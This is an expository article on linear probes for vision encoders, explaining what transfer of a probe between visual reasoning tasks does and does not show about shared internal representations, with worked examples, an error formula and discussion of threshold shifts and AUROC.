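# Transfer of linear probes across visual reasoning tasks as evidence of shared internal representations

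## Linear probes and the argument from transfer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what information those numbers carry. In computer vision, the network is usually an encoder, the part of a vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Researchers can probe for anything about the image that has a definite answer, such as whether a pedestrian is in the scene, how many dots there are, or whether two lines are parallel. Some researchers train a probe on one visual task and apply it, unchanged, to a different one. If it still scores well, they conclude that the encoder represents something the two tasks share. When both tasks involve geometry, they may conclude that the encoder has a common, structured representation of geometry.

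*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) describes vision encoders as increasingly the perceptual backbone of multimodal systems, which take in pictures as well as text. When such a system gives a wrong answer about a picture, the encoder may have lost the relevant detail, or the language model may have received it and failed to use it. A probe helps to distinguish these cases. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered street scenes that differed in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced, and trained probes at every layer of six small models to tell the versions apart. The probes could detect presence from the middle layers of the encoder onward, but no layer in any of the six models had a separate direction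 for orientation.

### How an image becomes features

Many current encoders are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied to image recognition. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix. The result is a token, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the patch. The encoder then adds learned numbers to each token to mark the patch's position, because later layers would otherwise have no information about where the patch was. One extra token, the class token, corresponds to no patch and, in the original design, summarizes the whole image. The tokens pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the "Base" size), which repeatedly mix information between tokens and transform each token separately. Because of this mixing,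 the final numbers in a patch's token depend on much more than that patch.

*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, in its geometry experiments. The encoder divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches of 32 by 32. With the class token, that makes 50 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 38,400 numbers in all.

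An image's features are the numbers an encoder produces for it. They can be treated as the coordinates of a point, which moves when the image changes. The experimenter chooses which numbers to count as features. Abdullaeva and colleagues kept all 50 tokens, which gives a space of 38,400 dimensions, whereas Sonthalia and colleagues kept only the class token when they probed vision transformers.

### What a linear probe computes

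For a yes/no task, a linear probe multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The probe computes s = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the constant. The answer is yes if s is above zero and no otherwise, which is the same as comparing the weighted sum w·x with a threshold of −b. For a numerical property, such as a length, the experimenter uses s itself as the estimate.

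The weights also have a geometric meaning, and the argument from transfer depends on it. The list w defines a direction in feature space, and w·x measures how far along that direction an image's point lies. The probe divides the space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to w. If a change in the image moves its point parallel to the boundary, the score stays the same, however large the move.

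To train a probe, the experimenter collects images with known answers, runs them through the encoder, and adjusts w and b until the "yes" images score high and the "no" images score low. The usual method converts each score s into a probability of "yes", 1/(1 + e^−s), and minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new images of the same task, called its own-task accuracy. Abdullaeva and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 test images for each task. Their probe first reduces the 38,400 features to 768 numbers, then turns those into a score for "yes" and a score for "no". Both stages are linear, so the difference between the two scores still has the form w·x + b.

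A frozen encoder's weights stay fixed while the probe trains, whereas a fine-tuned encoder trains along with the probe, so its features shift to suit the task. A probe's accuracy on a frozen encoder therefore reflects what the encoder's earlier training left in the features, while accuracy with a fine-tuned encoder also partly reflects training on the task. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) preferred linear classifiers on frozen features because fine-tuning can make up for things an encoder failed to learn in its original training, and so hide the failure. A linear classifier is too inflexible to do this. Linear classifiers also need little tuning, which was a practical advantage in a comparison of 66 models on 27 datasets that required 1,782 separate evaluations.

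### Why a linear readout

Several groups had the idea of training a small classifier on a network's internal numbers at about the same time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea in language research to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from the lists of numbers that represent words. In vision, the idea comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it.

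Alain and Bengio asked why the later layers of a trained network make it fairly easy to classify photographs with a weighted sum, when a weighted sum of the raw pixels fails. The pixels contain at least as much information about the image as any later layer, because each layer computes its output from the one before and so can lose information but never add any. When Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with a thousand possible labels, the error rate was 99% on the input pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

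The network had put the information into a more convenient form without adding any. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph helps a person who has to run. A linear probe measures this convenience. The standard is not arbitrary, because the last step of an ordinary image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the final features towards a form in which a weighted sum can separate the classes.

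A linear readout is also preferable because training one is a convex problem, with no false optima to get stuck in, so a poor score is hard to blame on bad luck in training. A very flexible readout would make the test too easy. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that such a readout could succeed by memorisation on any encoder that gives different images different features.

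Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the labels that the network was already learning to predict. They briefly mentioned that one could use any other set of labels to test whether information about a chosen factor is present in a given part of the model. Most later probing has followed that suggestion. According to Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), the standard practice in the field is to train a linear probe and count the factor as represented if the accuracy is high. They dispute this practice in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*

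### The transfer experiment

Suppose an experimenter has two tasks. In the first, each image shows two separate line segments, and the question is whether they are equally long. In the second, each image shows a triangle, and the question is whether it is isosceles (has two equally long sides). The experimenter trains a probe on the segments (the source task), fixes w and b, and then tests it on the triangles (the target task), counting a "yes" as "isosceles". The probe's score on the triangles is the transfer accuracy.

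An invented example with two features per image shows what the result depends on. The two encoders below give identical features for the segments, so training produces the same probe for both, with weight 1 on the first feature, weight 0 on the second (which never varies among the segment images), and b = −2.

| Image | Features, encoder A | Score | Features, encoder B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
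| Equal segments | (3, 0) | +1 | (3, 0) | +1 |
| Unequal segments | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Isosceles triangle | (3, 5) | +1 | (1, 7) | −1 |
| Triangle with no equal sides | (1, 5) | −1 | (1, 5) | −1 |

With encoder A, the segment probe classifies every triangle correctly. The triangles lie far from the segments in feature space, but equal lengths shift the features in the same direction in both kinds of image. With encoder B, the probe outputs "no" for every triangle, so it is right half the time on a balanced test set. Encoder B's features still contain the information about triangles, because a new probe with its weight on the second feature would classify them all correctly. Probes trained and tested on the same task therefore reach 100% accuracy on both tasks with both encoders, and only the transfer test distinguishes the encoders.

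Neuroscientists have used the same design on brain recordings for years. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) explains it with a classifier that is trained to distinguish apples from bananas using the brain activity of people looking at the fruit, then tested on activity recorded while they touch it. Success would be evidence that the brain region represents the fruit independently of the sense involved. The paper also reviews a real counterpart of encoder B. Dinstein and colleagues recorded brain activity while people performed and watched the three hand gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one region of the parietal cortex, one classifier could identify performed gestures and another could identify watched ones, but a classifier trained on one kind failed on the other. The region may contain two separate codes, carried by intermingled groups of neurons.

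The published case closest to the invented one is from Abdullaeva and colleagues. They ran the experiment on all pairs of eight geometry tasks and inferred "family-level transfer" from the resulting transfer matrix, a table with source tasks as rows and target tasks as columns.

### The argument in steps

Anyone who interprets a result like encoder A's usually has in mind the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks encode concepts as consistent directions in feature space. The classic example comes from language models, where the step from "queen" to "king" runs roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish this hypothesis from the success of a probe. A linear classifier may separate images with a property from those without it even when no single direction describes how the features change as the property changes. When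 a probe also transfers, that seems to justify concluding that the encoder has such a direction. This inference has four premises, and a reader can accept any one of them while rejecting the next.

1. The probe does better on the target task than a probe with no relevant information would. Abdullaeva and colleagues report accuracies for some pairs of tasks far above the half or so that guessing would give, and a probe whose weights were fixed before it met a single target image had no chance to learn the answers.

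2. The best explanation is a direction in feature space that the answers to both tasks follow. A linear probe has nothing to carry over except one direction and one threshold, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive, for a probe that learns shape from red objects and faces blue ones, that errors fall as the shape directions of the two colours come into line.

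3. That direction stands for a geometric property, not an accident of how the pictures were made. Pictures from the two tasks can look quite different, as segments and triangles do, so that the geometric relation seems to be the main thing they have in common.

4. Such directions amount to a structured geometric representation. Uselis and colleagues prove that if readouts trained on some combinations of concepts are to work reliably on all the others, then under standard training the features must be a sum of separate parts, one for each concept, with the directions of different concepts at right angles.

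Many people add to these premises the claim that the model uses this representation when it produces its own answers. Experiments such as one by Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make this claim more plausible. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, they amplified the information about object positions that the encoder passes to the language model, which corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers about photographs of everyday scenes.

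## Three different things called transfer

In the invented example of segments and triangles, the pictures changed while the property that determined the answer, the equality of two lengths, stayed the same. Researchers also speak of transfer when the pictures stay the same and the question changes, and when they retrain the encoder itself on the source task before testing it on the target task. All three produce similar-looking transfer matrices, but a high or low number means something different in each.

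| Experiment | Trained on the source task | New in the target task |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of image | Probe only | Images |
| New question | Probe only | Question |
| Fine-tuning transfer | Encoder or whole model | Question, and usually the images too |

### The same question about a new kind of image

An experimenter can train a probe to tell twos from threes in handwritten digits and then test it on pictures of hands with two or three fingers raised. Sonthalia and colleagues, who studied 46 encoders with concepts like this one, call each visually distinct kind of image, such as digits or fingers, a regime. The phrases "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" share a symbol that makes the link between them explicit, but the two images have very little in common at the pixel level.

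The correct answer means the same thing in both regimes, so a probe could transfer if the encoder represented number along the same direction for every kind of picture. A failure like encoder B's therefore counts against a shared direction, unless a badly placed threshold caused it. Success supports a shared direction, but less strongly when the regimes also share a simpler visual cue. For example, three dots may cover more of the picture than two dots, and three spheres more than two spheres, so a probe could transfer from dots to spheres by measuring area.

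Engineers call the practical version of this problem domain adaptation. A system that works on one kind of input, such as webcam pictures, has to work on another, such as pictures from a better camera. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) contrasts domain adaptation with its own subject, in which the required output changes.

### A new question about the same kind of image

Suppose every image shows two line segments, and an experimenter trains a probe to answer whether they are parallel, then scores its answers as if the question had been whether they are perpendicular. No pair can be both, so a probe that detected only parallel lines would wrongly answer "no" to every perpendicular pair and correctly answer "no" to nearly all the others. On a balanced test it would score 50% at best, and less if some of the other pairs were parallel.

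A score well above 50% would therefore mean that the probe responds to a property other than parallelism, one that distinguishes the "yes" images from the "no" images in both tasks. The experimenter would then have to identify that property.

The geometry tasks that Abdullaeva and colleagues used are mostly of this type, but they generated separate images for each task, so the kind of picture changes along with the question. One task shows a circle and asks whether AB is a diameter, and another shows a polygon and asks whether it is symmetric about the vertical axis. The parallel and perpendicular tasks come closest to changing only the question, since both ask about AB and CD. Zamir and colleagues labelled every image for every task, so differences in transfer could not come from differences in the pictures.

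There are at least three candidates for what makes the "yes" answers go together.

#### Logical dependence

The answer to one question may settle the answer to another. Several such relations hold among the properties in the geometry tasks:

| Properties | Relation |
|---|---|
| AB and CD are parallel; AB and CD are perpendicular | Never both true |
| Angle ABC is a right angle; A, B and C lie on one line | Never both true |
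| AB is a diameter of a circle with centre O; A, O and B lie on one line | The first implies the second. The reverse holds if A and B are different points on the circle |
| Triangle ABC fits in a semicircle, with one side as the diameter; triangle ABC has a right angle | Always both true or both false |
| P and Q are mirror images in the line y = x; PQ is perpendicular to that line | The first implies the second. The reverse holds if the midpoint of PQ is on the line |

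The semicircle relation is Thales' theorem together with its converse. If AC is a diameter and B is any other point on the circle, the angle at B is a right angle. Conversely, the longest side of a right-angled triangle is a diameter of the circle through its three corners. The corresponding benchmark questions are not quite equivalent, because one of them asks only about the angle at B. If a triangle has its right angle at A, it fits in a semicircle, but the correct answer about angle ABC is "no".

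These relations do not match the benchmark's categories, which follow the school curriculum. The tasks on parallel and perpendicular lines are in the same category, although two lines cannot be both. The diameter and collinearity tasks are in different categories, although they are logically linked. Abdullaeva and colleagues use "family-level transfer" to mean transfer within one of these curriculum categories, so tasks in the same family need not have answers that agree.

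Even where one answer implies another, the transfer accuracy depends on the test images. Take a probe that detects perfectly whether three points lie on one line, and apply it to A, O and B in the diameter task. It answers "yes" to every diameter, so it gets that half of a balanced test right. Its accuracy on the whole test is

½ + ½ × q

where q is the share of the "no" images in which A, O and B do not lie on one line. If every "no" image shows a chord that misses the centre, q is 1 and the probe scores 100%. If every "no" image shows a segment that runs through the centre but stops short of the circle, q is 0 and the same probe scores 50%. The logical relation is identical in the two cases.

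A theorem also doesn't show how an encoder arrives at an answer. A triangle fits in a semicircle exactly when the centre of the circle through its corners lies on one of its sides. An encoder could detect that the centre lies on a side without registering any angle. A right-angle probe might then fail on the semicircle task, despite Thales' theorem, while a collinearity probe succeeded.

#### A broader property

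Parallel lines, right angles and symmetric shapes are all more orderly than figures drawn at random. Three random points rarely lie on one line, and two random lines are rarely perpendicular. If an encoder has a direction that separates orderly figures from haphazard ones, a probe trained on parallel lines can use it to achieve high accuracy on its own task. That probe will then tend to classify right angles as positive too.

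In that case the two tasks would share a direction related to geometry. But the direction would represent regularity in general, and the encoder might have no separate representation of parallelism or of angle. The probe's score would also depend on the choice of "no" images. If all the "no" images in the perpendicular task showed parallel lines, a probe for regularity would output "yes" for every image and score 50%.

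#### A side effect of the drawing method

The "yes" images of two tasks may also resemble each other because of the program that drew them. In the geometry benchmark, every corner has whole-number coordinates between −20 and 20. A program could make a parallel pair by copying a segment to another place, and a perpendicular pair by also turning the copy 90 degrees. Copies of long segments would often run off the grid, and if the program discarded those, the "yes" images in both tasks would contain shorter segments than the "no" images. A probe that measured only length would then transfer between the tasks without any information about direction.

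### Shared measurements without transfer

Conversely, an encoder can use the same measurements for two tasks and show no transfer between them. In the simplest case, its only feature is the angle between the two lines, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The parallel probe outputs "yes" below 1 degree, and the perpendicular probe outputs "yes" above 89. Both probes use the same feature and are perfect on their own tasks, but the parallel probe outputs "no" for every perpendicular pair, so its transfer accuracy is 50%, or lower if the test includes parallel pairs.

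An experimenter could repair this probe by reversing its answers and moving its threshold. In other cases no such repair is possible. Consider an encoder that measures the slopes of the two lines, m₁ and m₂, and whose features are three quantities computed from them: m₁² + m₂², the product m₁m₂, and the square of that product. Parallel lines have equal slopes, and perpendicular lines have slopes whose product is −1 (leaving aside vertical lines, which have no slope). Two linear probes on these features are

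parallel score = 0.1 − (m₁² + m₂²) + 2m₁m₂ = 0.1 − (m₁ − m₂)²

perpendicular score = −0.9 − 2m₁m₂ − (m₁m₂)² = 0.1 − (m₁m₂ + 1)²

In each equation, the middle expression is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as a linear probe requires, and the last expression shows why the probe works. The parallel score is above zero only if the slopes are equal or nearly equal, and the perpendicular score is above zero only if their product is −1 or close to it. As long as no image contains lines that are almost, but not exactly, parallel or perpendicular, both probes make no errors on their own tasks.

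| Slopes | m₁² + m₂² | m₁m₂ | (m₁m₂)² | Parallel score | Perpendicular score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (parallel) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 0.1 | −24.9 |
| 2 and −½ (perpendicular) | 4.25 | −1 | 1 | −6.15 | 0.1 |
| 3 and ½ (neither) | 9.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −6.15 | −6.15 |

The parallel probe gives the perpendicular pair the same score, −6.15, as the pair that is neither parallel nor perpendicular. No threshold on that score can separate them, and reversing the answers does not help. Yet both probes use only measurements that the encoder computes from the same two slopes. The probes fail to transfer because "parallel" and "perpendicular" are different relations between slopes, so each probe has to combine the measurements differently.

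A probe's failure to transfer between two questions is therefore weak evidence that an encoder handles them separately. For most pairs of questions, we would expect transfer to fail even if the encoder used the same excellent geometric measurements for both. Failure is stronger evidence when the question stays the same and only the kind of image changes, because a shared direction, if the encoder had one, would be the right one for both tasks.

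### Fine-tuning transfer

The encoder stays fixed in the experiments described so far. Other studies train a network on the source task and measure how this affects performance on the target task. *Taskonomy* is the historical model for tables of such results. According to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), it was the first and best-known attempt to learn which visual tasks transfer to which.

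Zamir and colleagues chose 26 tasks, from edge detection to estimating depth and recognising types of room, and assembled four million indoor images from about 600 buildings. They trained a network for each task. To test transfer from one task to another, they froze the source network's encoder and trained a small new readout on its features, using a limited number of labelled examples of the target task. They used the readout's performance to measure how close the two tasks were. The full study required about 3,000 readouts and nearly 48,000 GPU hours.

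The new readout makes this a different test from probe transfer. Encoder B in the invented example failed the transfer test but would pass a test like the one in *Taskonomy*. A high score there means that features learned from the source task contain information about the target in an accessible form, but not that the two tasks use the same direction.

Zamir and colleagues also found that transfer worked better from estimating surface directions to estimating depth than the reverse. One might expect the opposite, because the direction a surface faces can be calculated from a depth map. Their practical aim was to reduce the need for labelled data, and for a set of ten tasks they could cut the number of labelled examples by about two thirds with almost no loss of performance.

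#### Thirteen perception tasks in vision-language models

*Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues, CVPR 2026) applies the idea to vision-language models, in which an encoder passes image features to a language model that writes the answer. The study used three sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and 13 tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about visual perception. The tasks include counting, judging which of two points is closer to the camera (relative depth), and choosing which of two images looks more like a third (visual similarity).

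They fine-tuned each model on one task at a time with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. They then tested it on all 13 tasks, with no training on the targets and no new readout, and repeated everything with four random seeds. Raw changes in accuracy are hard to compare between easy and hard tasks, so they divided each change by the room left for improvement:

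gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before)

They call this the Perfection Gap Factor and set the ceiling at 100% for the main results. In their example, which uses a ceiling of 95%, a rise from 90% to 93% counts as 0.60, and a rise from 40% to 50% counts as only 0.18. The gain cannot exceed 1, but it can fall far below −1 when a nearly perfect model gets worse, so large negative values should be interpreted with care.

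Positive transfer grew with model size. Sachdeva and colleagues looked for groups of tasks in which training on any one task helped all the others. The largest such groups had three or four tasks in the two smaller models, but the largest model had one with nine. That model also had a group of four tasks that all harmed one another: detecting synthetic images, multi-view reasoning, object localization and semantic correspondence. Averaged over source tasks, the perceptual tasks they class as low-level, such as relative depth, gave and received the most help.

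The supplement to *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* gives the full matrices, and individual cells are less orderly than the averages:

| Source → target | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object localization → visual similarity | −0.25 | −1.94 | +0.57 |
| Visual similarity → object localization | −0.02 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Semantic → visual correspondence | +0.22 | +0.48 | +0.59 |
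| Functional → visual correspondence | −0.03 | −0.78 | +0.27 |
| Counting → counting | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Counting → relative depth | +0.34 | +0.08 | +0.25 |

The value of −1.94 corresponds to a drop from about 85% to 56.5% on visual similarity after the middle-sized model trained on choosing the better of two boxes around an object. In the largest model, the same training produced a large gain. In all three correspondence tasks, the model sees a point in one image and picks the matching point among four in another. In the middle-sized model, training on matches by meaning raised accuracy on visual matches from about 69% to 84%, while training on matches by function lowered it to 45%. If the table measured how much two tasks have in common, it would be hard to explain why two such similar sources have such opposite effects, or why the conflict disappears in a larger model.

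The counting results are even odder, because training the smallest model on 250,000 counting examples slightly lowered its score on the benchmark's counting questions but considerably improved its judgements of depth. The improvement in depth therefore did not come from better counting.

Some of the positive transfer may have little to do with the content of the source task. In the largest model, training on any of the other twelve tasks raised visual similarity by between 0.56 and 0.68. Calculating from the published accuracies, this model started at about 62% on that task, well below the middle-sized model's 85%, and ended between 83% and 88% whatever the source. On art style, where the model chooses between two paintings, it started at about 50%, which is chance, and again every source helped. Such uniform gains suggest that the large model had some general difficulty with the questions,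 perhaps a bias towards one of the options, which almost any multiple-choice training reduced. Sachdeva and colleagues instead favour the explanation that larger models learn more general features and that tasks draw on "shared or competing representational substructures". They acknowledge that the multiple-choice format may hide patterns of transfer that would appear in free answers.

The cause matters less when choosing training data. In a preliminary experiment with the middle-sized model, Sachdeva and colleagues picked source tasks for four target tasks based on their measured gains. For two of the targets, jigsaw puzzles and object localization, training on the resulting mixture worked better than training on the target task itself.

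#### Why fine-tuning gains do not describe a fixed encoder

When a probe transfers on a frozen encoder, it must rely on structure that was already in the features. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the target task can improve for several reasons. The features may contain new information, or the same information in a form that is easier to read. Or the features may have changed little, and the language model may have become better at using them or at answering in the expected way. Target accuracy does not distinguish between these causes.

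Poor transfer also means something different for probes than for fine-tuning. Training a probe on a frozen encoder cannot damage the encoder, so a transfer accuracy below one half means only that the probe is wrong more often than right on the new task. A negative gain after fine-tuning means that the model performs worse on a task than it did before.

In *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) give direct evidence that a gain from fine-tuning need not involve new information. They took the CLIP encoder that Abdullaeva and colleagues probed and fine-tuned it on eight image datasets. For each dataset, they then looked for a matrix W that approximately maps the original encoder's features at some layer, x, to the fine-tuned encoder's final features, and passed Wx to the fine-tuned model's classifier. The accuracy was often within a percentage point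 of full fine-tuning. On handwritten digits it was 99.0%, against 99.4% for the fine-tuned model and 98.7% for an ordinary linear probe.

The matrix and the classifier together are still a linear readout, so this accuracy was already available from the original features. But with RoBERTa, a language model, O'Brien and colleagues reached only 66% on a test of recognising emotions in messages, compared with 91% for fine-tuning. None of the linear maps they fitted could reproduce what the fine-tuned network did on that test.

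Abdullaeva and colleagues combine both kinds of experiment in one table of geometry results. They ran every pair of tasks with a frozen encoder and again with an encoder fine-tuned on the source task. Fine-tuned encoders produced 14 of the 25 transfer accuracies they single out.

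## When a transferred probe succeeds: direction, threshold and noise

With a frozen encoder, a probe's transfer accuracy depends on how closely the concept directions of the two tasks line up. It also depends on how far apart the target task's "yes" and "no" images lie in feature space, how much their scores scatter, and whether the probe's threshold still falls between the two groups' scores. Yang and colleagues derived a formula for the error rate that includes the first three factors and assumes the threshold is in the right place.

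### Concept directions and alignment

Take a concept with two values, square and circle, that appears in two contexts, red and blue. The concept direction in each context is the difference between two averages:

v = average features of red squares − average features of red circles

u = average features of blue squares − average features of blue circles

The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle. The alignment α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

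α = (v·u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

The same scheme applies to two tasks if the source and target pictures are the contexts and "yes" and "no" are the values. In the invented example of segments and triangles, the segment direction is (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (2, 0). With encoder A, the triangle direction is (3, 5) − (1, 5) = (2, 0), so α is 1. With encoder B, the triangle direction is (1, 7) − (1, 5) = (0, 2), so α is 0.

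Alignment also measures how much of a concept direction survives a change of context. Let p be the average of v and u, and q half their difference, so that v = p + q and u = p − q. The shared part is p, and q is the part that changes sign with the context. If v and u are equally long, then

α = (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²) / (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

Alignment is therefore negative whenever the context-dependent part is longer than the shared part.

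### The error formula

Suppose an experimenter trains a shape probe on red images and tests it on blue ones. Yang and colleagues use the simplest probe, whose weight vector w has length 1 and points along v.

1. Re-centre the blue images by subtracting the midpoint between the average blue square and the average blue circle. The two averages are still u apart, but zero now lies halfway between them, so they sit at u/2 and −u/2.

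2. Score the averages. Since w = v/‖v‖, the average blue square scores w·u/2 = ½‖u‖α, and the average blue circle scores −½‖u‖α. The gap between them is ‖u‖α, so poor alignment shrinks it.

3. Add the scatter of individual images. Assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

4. Count the errors. The probe outputs "square" for scores above zero, so it misclassifies a square that falls more than ½‖u‖α below the average for squares. The probability of this is Φ(−‖u‖α/2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. By symmetry, circles have the same error rate.

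The result is

transfer error ≈ Φ(−‖u‖α / 2σ)

Suppose that the two blue averages are four standard deviations apart, so ‖u‖/σ = 4. The error is then Φ(−2α):

| Alignment α | Angle between directions | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 16% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 42% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| −0.5 | 120° | 84% |

### From accuracy back to alignment

High transfer accuracy does not require the two directions to coincide. At 60 degrees apart, the probe in this example is still right 84% of the time. If the blue averages were ten standard deviations apart, the same angle would give more than 99%. (Uselis and colleagues' theorem concerns a stronger demand, reliable transfer to every combination of concepts.)

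A given transfer accuracy therefore does not correspond to a fixed angle between probes. The accuracy of a probe trained directly on the target task can help calibrate it, because that probe has an alignment of 1 with the target direction. Suppose that probe scores 98% and the transferred probe scores 84%. These accuracies correspond to margins of about two and one standard deviations, respectively, so the transferred probe's alignment is about 0.5 if scores vary equally along both probes.

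Conversely, two directions can be related even when transfer accuracy is near chance. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√n in size, which is 0.005 for the 38,400 features in the geometry experiments. A cosine of 0.1 would be about twenty times larger and very unlikely to arise by chance, yet the probe in the worked example would be right only 58% of the time. The comparison with random directions somewhat overstates how unlikely such a cosine is, because real features vary much more in some directions than in others. A fairer baseline uses directions computed in the same way from unrelated labels.

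An accuracy far below one half is as informative as one far above it. With α = −0.5, the probe is wrong 84% of the time, so reversing its answers would make it right 84% of the time. The two tasks then share an axis but encode "yes" at opposite ends of it.

Training on several contexts at once can make up for low alignment. Yang and colleagues studied translation directions in Google's language model Gemma 4 by subtracting the features of words such as "man" from those of their translations. Across 18 pairs of languages, the differences for two word pairs had an average cosine of only 0.21. Yet a probe trained on 40 word pairs classified the words in 40 other pairs by language with 94% accuracy. Averaging many differences cancels much of what is peculiar to each word. If the differences are all equally long, the average of 40 has an alignment of about 0.43 with a new one, twice that of a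 single difference.

### Probes that cancel noise

An ordinary trained probe does not usually point along the difference of the averages. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain why with a classifier that reads two measurements from a brain scan. One contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise correlated with the noise in the first. The classifier gives the second measurement a negative weight because subtracting it removes some of the noise from the first.

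This helps on the source task but can hurt on the target. Suppose the two features have exactly the same noise in the source images, so subtracting the second from the first removes it. In the target images, the concept moves the first feature as before, but the noise in the second feature has the opposite sign, so subtracting the second feature doubles the noise. If the first feature alone would give an error of 2%, the transferred probe has an error of 16%, the same as with α = 0.5 in the table, even though the two concept directions are identical. For a trained probe, the α in the formula should therefore be the cosine between the probe's weights and u, with σ measured along those weights.

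*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested a similar prediction by changing the model and keeping the question the same. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four language models, then applied them unchanged to versions of these models further trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. This training had rotated the direction from the average safe request to the average harmful one by 30 to 35 degrees. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation between the two groups, more than the 82% to 86% expected if rotation were the only cause of loss and both groups scattered equally in all directions.

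One possible reason is that some of the rotation was in directions that the trained probes gave no weight. But the pattern comes from only four models, and in their chat versions the deviations from the prediction went both ways. Tsatsos concludes that measuring transfer directly is better than inferring it from an angle. Angles also depend on how the features are scaled. When Tsatsos left the features unscaled in one model, the cosine between the original and rotated directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data, because a few features with very large values dominated it.

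### When the threshold is in the wrong place

The formula's most important assumption is the re-centring in the first step, which uses information about the target images that a transferred probe does not have. A transferred probe keeps the constant b from the source task, so the target images may all lie on one side of its threshold.

A third invented encoder, C, gives the same segment features as A and B, but isosceles triangles have features (6, 5) and triangles with no equal sides have (4, 5). The triangle direction is (2, 0), so its alignment with the segment direction is 1. The segment probe computes the first feature minus 2, which gives 4 for the isosceles triangles and 2 for the others. Both scores are above zero, so the probe classifies every triangle as isosceles and scores 50% on a balanced test, the same accuracy as with encoder B, which has no shared direction.

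To include such a shift in the formula, let δ be the score of the midpoint between the two target averages. Re-centring would make it zero. On a balanced test, the error becomes

½ Φ(−(½‖u‖α + δ)/σ) + ½ Φ(−(½‖u‖α − δ)/σ)

where the two halves come from the "yes" images and the "no" images. With perfect alignment and ‖u‖/σ = 4, as before:

| Shift δ | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
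| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 1σ | 92% | 58% |
| 2σ | 75% | 75% |
| 3σ | 58% | 92% |
| 4σ | 51% | 99% |

A shift as large as the distance between the "yes" and "no" averages is enough to make the probe give the same answer almost every time. Such shifts are plausible when the kind of picture changes. Going from two segments to a triangle changes an image much more than making two segments equal, and some of the resulting shift in feature space may be along the probe's direction. Some rows of the published geometry matrix look like they came from a probe that always gives the same answer.

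A perfectly aligned probe with a shift of 3σ scores 58%, the same as a well-centred probe with an alignment of 0.1. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, but the share of "yes" answers is 92% for the shifted probe and 50% for the badly aligned one.

A shift alone cannot explain an accuracy far below 50%. If the alignment is positive and both groups scatter equally, a larger shift moves the accuracy closer to 50% but never below it.

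#### Scores without a threshold

A common solution is to report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" image scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" image. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the AUROC, so encoder C gets 1. Under the assumptions of the error formula, the AUROC is Φ(‖u‖α/√2σ). In the worked example, it is 0.998 for α = 1, 0.92 for α = 0.5, 0.61 for α = 0.1 and 0.08 for α = −0.5, regardless of the shift.

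Alternatively, the experimenter can re-centre the target features by subtracting their overall average. This requires no labels, as long as half the target images are "yes". If 80% were "yes", the average would lie closer to the "yes" group, and subtracting it would leave a shift of 1.2σ in the worked example. Neither remedy fully works if the target set mixes several kinds of picture, each with its own shift. Computing a separate AUROC for each kind is then better.

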